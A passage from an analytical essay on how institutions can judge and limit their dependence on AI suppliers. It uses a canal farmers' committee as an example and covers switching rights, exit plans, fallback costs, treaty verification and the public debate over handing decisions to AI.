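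Two weeks later, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use in operations in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). In September, after the six months were up, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said it had already moved about 90% of the classified work (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

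The model should have been fairly easy to replace. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that it sat on top of existing software, appeared only in certain places and could not issue weapon commands. But people had built other tools around it. The American radio station WDEZ reported that the software company Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its military system, Maven, and that developers would lose the AI agents they had made to sift through data. Some staff deliberately delayed the switch, and Air Force Times found others preparing to go back to Claude once the dispute was over.

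The officials in charge say the move went well. Michael said that users of Maven liked the newer ChatGPT better than Claude. Palantir's technology chief said in October that the replacement was complete and had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men have an interest in saying so, and nobody has published a comparison of the work before and after. Michael did admit that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, and said this would have been a mistake even without the dispute.

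An institution that waited for the courts to settle whether it could keep Anthropic as its supplier would have changed its plans twice in a month. In late August a district judge found the government's actions against Anthropic unlawful (FedScoop, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, 2026). Four weeks later an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of the company (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

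### Losing a model in one evening

The Pentagon had months to leave, but other customers lost access to two models without warning. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, it disabled both models for every customer (Anthropic 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*). Parts of the US National Security Agency also lost Mythos 5 that month (DiMolfetta 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). Anthropic had restored access by 1 July (Zafar 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*).

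If a canal had lost its sensors for those nineteen days in a dry June, its farmers could have lost much of their maize. But Anthropic's other models kept working, so a committee that had already tested one of them could have switched to it the same evening. Switching to another Anthropic model wouldn't have helped if the order had covered the whole company. An institution outside the United States should have at least one replacement that a US order can't take away, such as neighbours who know how to keep watch.

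### What the law gives a customer who wants to leave

The Data Act gives customers in the EU a right to switch between "data processing services". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) expects this to cover most providers of cloud software, platforms and infrastructure. The switching rules don't mention AI models. A model rented over the internet may well count as such a service, but an institution should write the same rights into its contract in case it doesn't.

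The Act has applied since 12 September 2025, according to Kennedys' *From hitch to switch*. Its main switching rules are:

- The provider can't require more than two months' notice.
- The move must then be complete within 30 days, and the provider has to keep the service running meanwhile. If 30 days is technically impossible, the provider must justify this and may take up to seven months.
- The customer then has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data.
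- From 12 January 2027 the provider may not charge for the switch. Until then it can charge no more than its direct costs.

If the farmers gave notice on 1 March, they could normally switch suppliers by the end of May and would have until the end of June to collect their data. In the slowest case, the move would take until December, after the harvest.

The right to switch has several gaps. Providers can charge a proportionate penalty for ending a fixed contract early, as Deloitte Legal points out. They don't have to hand over trade secrets, so the farmers could take their meter readings but probably not the model that interprets them. The ban on switching charges doesn't cover services built mainly for one customer, which might include a canal's AI. The European Commission has proposed more exemptions for smaller providers and custom-made services. According to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital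 Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, these would cover only contracts made on or before 12 September 2025.

These rules also work only if the supplier still exists and is allowed to serve its customer. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since 17 January 2025, goes further by requiring banks and other financial firms to have an exit plan for every outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. The plan has to allow for the supplier failing or its service getting worse. Firms have to identify alternatives, work out how to move the service and its data, test the plan sufficiently and review it regularly.

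Under rules in force since March 2022, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority asks British banks and insurers to prepare for two kinds of exit from important suppliers: a planned exit, for commercial or strategic reasons, and a "stressed exit", such as when the supplier fails or goes bankrupt. A bank may be able to move its data in an orderly way during a planned exit, but in a stressed exit it may have to manage with the copies it already holds. These rules don't apply to a farmers' committee or a parliament, but either could copy them. The assessor should ask for plans for both kinds of exit, because a contract with a long notice period covers only the planned one.

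### What stays behind, and what it costs

The hardest thing to move may be what the AI has learned about its users. Allison Stanger, a political scientist writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that the history and corrections a person builds up with one firm's system can't be transferred to a competitor's. She wants people to be able to take this context with them, as they can keep a phone number when they change carriers. An institution can keep much of this context outside the AI from the start. After each dispute, the canal's committee could record the facts, the ruling and the reason in its own files, so that a new judge, human or machine, could follow the earlier cases.

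The farmers could also keep a model on a computer they own. Stanger mentions new laptops that can run models nearly as good as the best ones, but she warns that the maker may still control what such a model is allowed to do. The farmers would need to make sure it runs without an internet connection and that nobody else can change its settings.

When leaving is expensive, the current supplier can also charge more. Suppose moving to a rival would cost the farms 20, mostly for new connections to the sensors and for reconstructing lost records. At the farms' usual discount factor of 0.9, paying an extra 2 every season is equivalent to paying 20 once. The supplier can therefore charge almost 2 a season more than a rival without losing the contract, which is a large part of the 5 a season that the sensors are worth to the farms. If the farmers keep their own records and so cut the cost of moving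 to 10, the limit on the overcharge falls to 1 a season.

A trial is the best way to find out what a move would cost. The farmers can give a second supplier last season's readings and forty old disputes, and compare its quotas and rulings with the originals. They should then run the canal with it for a week, since a file may open perfectly well and still lack something that the gates need. The assessor can use the following checklist for both kinds of exit:

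| | A member leaves | The institution leaves its supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period | About one season, so that the others can reorganise the watch. Nobody else's consent is needed. | Longer than the replacement takes to start. A second plan assumes no notice at all. |
| Data and property taken along | The deposit, the farm's own readings and its share of anything the members can divide | Readings, past rulings with reasons, and the AI's instructions, copied every week to a place the supplier doesn't control |
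| Tested replacement | The remaining farms have run the watch without the largest farm. | Another model, or people, have done a full week's work within the past year. |
| Who pays | The leaver pays its share of existing debts, but nothing toward later projects. | The supplier pays if it ends the contract early. The farms keep a reserve, because a bankrupt supplier can't pay. |

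## Deciding what to do with a design that fails

The farmers might be right to adopt the scheme even if the checks show that the canal's rules would collapse without the AI, or that the farms couldn't replace the AI's supplier before the maize died. People rely on things that can fail, such as bridges and banks, when the benefit is large and they have prepared for the failure. The assessor has to compare the AI's benefits with the harm that depending on it is likely to cause.

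### Weighing the gain against the loss

Suppose an AI-run scheme is worth 10 more per year to its members than the best version without AI. The AI support has a 3% chance of failing each year, and if it fails, the scheme collapses and the members lose 400, including the benefits lost in later years. The expected loss is 3% of 400, or 12 a year. That is more than the gain of 10, so the members should prefer the version without AI.

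Now suppose that a fallback costs 2 a year to maintain and cuts the loss from a collapse to 100. The expected loss falls to 3 a year. The members gain 10, pay 2 and lose 3 on average, which leaves them 5 a year better off. The answer changes with the chance of losing the AI:

| Chance of losing the AI in a year | Net gain without the fallback | Net gain with the fallback | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
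| 0.5% | +8 | +7.5 | AI without the fallback |
| 1% | +6 | +7 | AI with the fallback |
| 3% | −2 | +5 | AI with the fallback |
| 5% | −10 | +3 | AI with the fallback |
| 10% | −30 | −2 | No AI |

The fallback is the best choice for any risk between about 0.7% and 8% a year, so the assessor needs only a rough estimate. A few good years don't narrow the estimate much. Even at a risk of 8% a year, the scheme would have a 43% chance of getting through ten years without trouble.

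The fallback also has to work when the members need it. If the chance of that is only 50%, the net gain at a 3% risk drops from 5 to 0.5. If the chance is below about 44%, the members would do better without the AI. An assessor should therefore count only a fallback that people have tried.

### Four responses

*Redesigning* the scheme makes sense if people or simple equipment could do the AI's job well enough for the rules to hold. The new version must pass the removal test, but it can still use the AI for speed. It can also give up part of the gain. In the example, it is better than the scheme with the fallback if it keeps more than 5 of the original gain of 10.

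The scheme can be *accepted with a working fallback* if its rules would fail without the AI but the members could still limit the damage. The fallback can be partial, like a hospital generator that powers only the operating theatres.

Members can also *accept the scheme for a fixed term*. This makes most sense when losing the AI would do little harm at first but more later, as people forget how to manage without it. Suppose a collapse would cost 100 in the first year and 50 more each year after that. At a 3% risk, the scheme is worth having while a collapse would cost less than 333. A collapse would cost 300 in the fifth year and 350 in the sixth, so the term should be five years at most. Members can use the time to build a fallback, and the scheme should end unless they vote to renew it.

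The members should *reject* the scheme if the expected loss exceeds the gain even with the best fallback, or if they could never undo the loss and nobody has shown that a fallback works. They should first compare the scheme with what they would have without it, because a fragile agreement may be better than none.

### Losses that nobody can undo

An expected value averages over many possible futures, but an institution gets only one of them. Suppose a scheme makes a community 5% richer every year, with a 3% chance each year that the community loses everything for good. Its expected wealth grows by almost 2% a year and is six times as large after a century. Yet the community has less than a 5% chance of avoiding that loss for a century. The average is high only because a community that avoided it would be over 130 times richer.

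Members can deal with this by setting a maximum risk of permanent loss before they compare averages. If they will accept a 5% chance of such a loss over fifty years, the yearly risk can be no more than about 0.1%.

Some permanent losses build up across many institutions. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over society in a way that is effectively irreversible, because losses in one area cause losses in others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers could use the money to shape policy and public opinion, and so become richer still. A calculation for one canal would leave out this wider loss, because one canal adds so little to it.

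The same limit has to apply to a decision to do without AI. If two countries reject a treaty because only an AI could check compliance, they may end up in an arms race that neither can undo.

### Every institution rests on tools

Failing an institution because it needs an AI may seem unfair, since a court would collapse without writing and a bank without electricity, yet nobody calls them unsound. The removal test already leaves water meters and ordinary software in place, so the disagreement is about which technologies an institution may depend on and still pass.

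Unlike an AI, writing has no supplier who can withdraw it, raise its price or change how it works overnight, and anyone who can read can check a written ruling. An AI can also select which facts a committee sees, which writing doesn't do. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the technology executive Tony Bader describes a recruiter who has the authority to choose candidates but considers only those on a shortlist that an AI drew up.

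Electricity is a harder case because a supplier can cut it off, but people already apply something like the removal test to it when they equip hospitals with backup generators.

The objection is right that whether a tool uses AI is a crude test. A small model that runs on the farmers' own computer and does sums they can check is much like a meter. A rented model that settles their disputes has a role closer to an official's. For any tool, the assessor can ask who could take it away or alter it, and whether the members would notice if it were altered.

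### Treaties that only an AI could check

A more serious objection is that some agreements may be impossible without AI. Countries sign arms treaties only if they can tell whether the others are cheating, and an AI may be able to check things that no human team could.

Before AI, countries often limited a treaty to what they could check. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963, the American and Soviet positions on a complete ban on nuclear tests differed only in how many inspections each side would allow on its territory every year. They never agreed on a number, and that summer they banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance, but left underground tests legal.

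The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 covers underground tests too. It has a worldwide network of stations that monitor the ground, sea and air for explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles. The network sends its data to the member states, which decide for themselves whether somebody has tested a weapon and what to do about it. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, but states imposed the penalties, through sanctions agreed in the UN Security Council. The treaty has never entered into force, because several of the countries that must ratify it have not done so.

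An AI could have the same limited job. Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, propose that Russia and the United States replace on-site nuclear inspections with satellites. Each side would open silo doors as the other's satellites passed over, and algorithms would help count and classify the bombers on airfields. This design would probably survive without the algorithms. Human analysts found hundreds of new Chinese missile silos in satellite images in 2021. The United States and the Soviet Union also kept to SALT II, an unratified treaty, until 1986, using satellites and other intelligence to check each other's compliance. Without the AI, analysts would count more slowly and miss more, but each government would still have its own evidence and its own missiles to respond with.

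Treaties about AI itself are harder to check because the evidence is secret. In July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing the automated development of AI, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that rival countries could jointly build an "evaluations bot" to examine a country's secret model and report only whether the model complied with the treaty. They estimated that the bot would take one to four years to develop, and it would work only if it were competent, trustworthy and hard to trick.

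Such a bot would have an advantage over any human inspector because its builders can make it forget what it has seen. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, propose using a model as a trusted third party that keeps no memory of earlier work and can send out only certain kinds of information. They argue that this could handle private calculations too complex for today's cryptography. The methods for replacing a mediator with talk may therefore not help here.

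If the bot failed, the countries could fall back on people. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors with more access can often replace advanced technology, and that interviews and protection for whistleblowers need no new technology. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds cameras in data centres, satellite images and suppliers' records to these options. But human inspectors would learn more secrets, and a country might refuse to let them in once the bot had gone.

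The treaty should settle this in advance. It could allow inspectors to enter if the bot has been out of service for thirty days, which would give the country that most dislikes inspectors a strong reason to keep the bot running. It could also list which limits continue without the bot. A limit on the number of data centres could stay in force, for instance, because inspectors can count them.

Both countries also have to accept the bot's evidence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check for themselves, and that no equivalent exists yet for AI systems. A government that the bot accuses can simply say the bot is wrong. States have usually preferred to do their own checking. In data from AMC Insights (2026), the parties to two-country treaties inspect each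 other 95% of the time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, likewise has the United States and China each run their own verification.

So the objection is partly right. A treaty that fails the removal test may be worth signing if the alternative is no treaty, and if governments keep the jobs of judging and punishing.

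### If AI is everywhere

AI may become so common that imagining its removal seems pointless. According to OECD figures that Bader cites, 20.2% of firms used AI in 2025, up from 8.7% two years earlier. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described a future in which AI is "so ingrained in society" that people have to rely on it without understanding it, according to The Washington Times (2025).

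This is a good reason to spend less time on the case in which all AI disappears. But an institution can lose a particular model or supplier however common AI is, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026. A supplier that is hard to replace also keeps its power over the institution.

Having many suppliers helps less if the same event can stop them all. Suppose an institution has two suppliers, each with a 3% chance of failing in a year, and would suffer a loss of 400 if both failed. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.09%, and the expected loss is 0.36 a year. If one percentage point of each supplier's risk instead comes from something that would stop both, such as a new law or a shared security flaw, the chance of losing both is just over 1%. The expected loss is then about 4.2 a year, nearly twelve times as much. As more institutions use the same few models,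 failures will also be more likely to hit neighbours who might otherwise have helped.

### Should people hand decisions to AI?

The removal test assumes that people want to be able to manage without AI. Some people in the AI industry think humanity should eventually hand some decisions to AI permanently, and the industry's leaders argued about this in public in November 2026.

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, 25 November), Mills (2026) reported that a common view inside Anthropic favoured giving some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Her unnamed sources said some employees believed humanity would do this, and in many cases should, as long as it was safe. Supporters argue that once an AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to hand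 over control is irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, saying that if the cars are statistically safer than human drivers, people should drive much less.

Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei also said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

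On the other side, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and at a conference that month he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reports in the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei wants AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He argued that even if an autocracy made decisions more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. He opposes letting AI govern society but has mixed views on letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a drug. He would also accept some limits on automation, for instance where AI helps to build the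 next AI. He accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its report.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Critics disagree about whether to believe his denial. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements. Mowshowitz objects instead that no company has a stable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligent AI, and he knows of no better alternative than not building it.

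Others expect a handover without wanting one. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, calls this the industry's "silent consensus". According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people agree on it because they think it's inevitable, and he urged his audience to reject it.

The comparison with cars is strongest where decisions are frequent, results are easy to measure and everyone agrees on which results are good. Cars make millions of trips and nobody wants a crash, whereas a country has few constitutional crises and people disagree about how each should have ended, so statistics could not show that an AI handles them better. Even if they could, people who want to govern themselves and accept that they will make some mistakes would still have reason to object.

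Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but it doesn't always give a clear answer. An AI that calculates the canal's quotas is completing a task, but also deciding who gets water. One way to tell in practice is to check whether the farmers could overrule the AI, and whether they ever have.

### What the farmers should do

The farmers don't have to give one answer for the whole draft. Suppose the AI has proposed a scheme with these four parts:

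| What the draft proposes | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model sets the quotas in a way that nobody can reproduce | Redesign | A printed formula would be cruder, but the farmers could apply it themselves. |
| An AI reads the sensors and reports thefts | Accept with a working fallback | The neighbours can restart their night watch. |
| An AI changes the gate schedule every morning | Accept for two seasons | Nobody knows yet how much water this saves, and the farmers still remember how to use fixed hours. |
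| An AI is the final judge of all disputes, under a clause that nobody may amend | Reject | The farmers couldn't undo a mistake. |

The choice is closest for the sensors. Suppose they are free and there is a 3% chance each season of losing them for good. At that risk, as calculated earlier, the neighbours' watch is better than sensors with no backup, but the sensors are better if the farmers can restart the watch after one lost season. The farmers would lose about as much by practising the watch one week in five as they would save. Practice would also let the draft pass the removal test, so the farmers should choose it unless they are sure they could restart the watch without it.

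If nobody is willing to keep watch, the farmers have to choose between the sensors and no agreement. At a 3% risk, the sensors alone are worth 31.5 to each farm in today's terms and no agreement is worth nothing, so the farmers should accept the sensors even though the scheme fails the test. But they should reject them if a collapse would leave each farm more than about $148,000 worse off than if it had never agreed. This could happen if the farmers had replaced their maize with vines that a single dry summer would kill.
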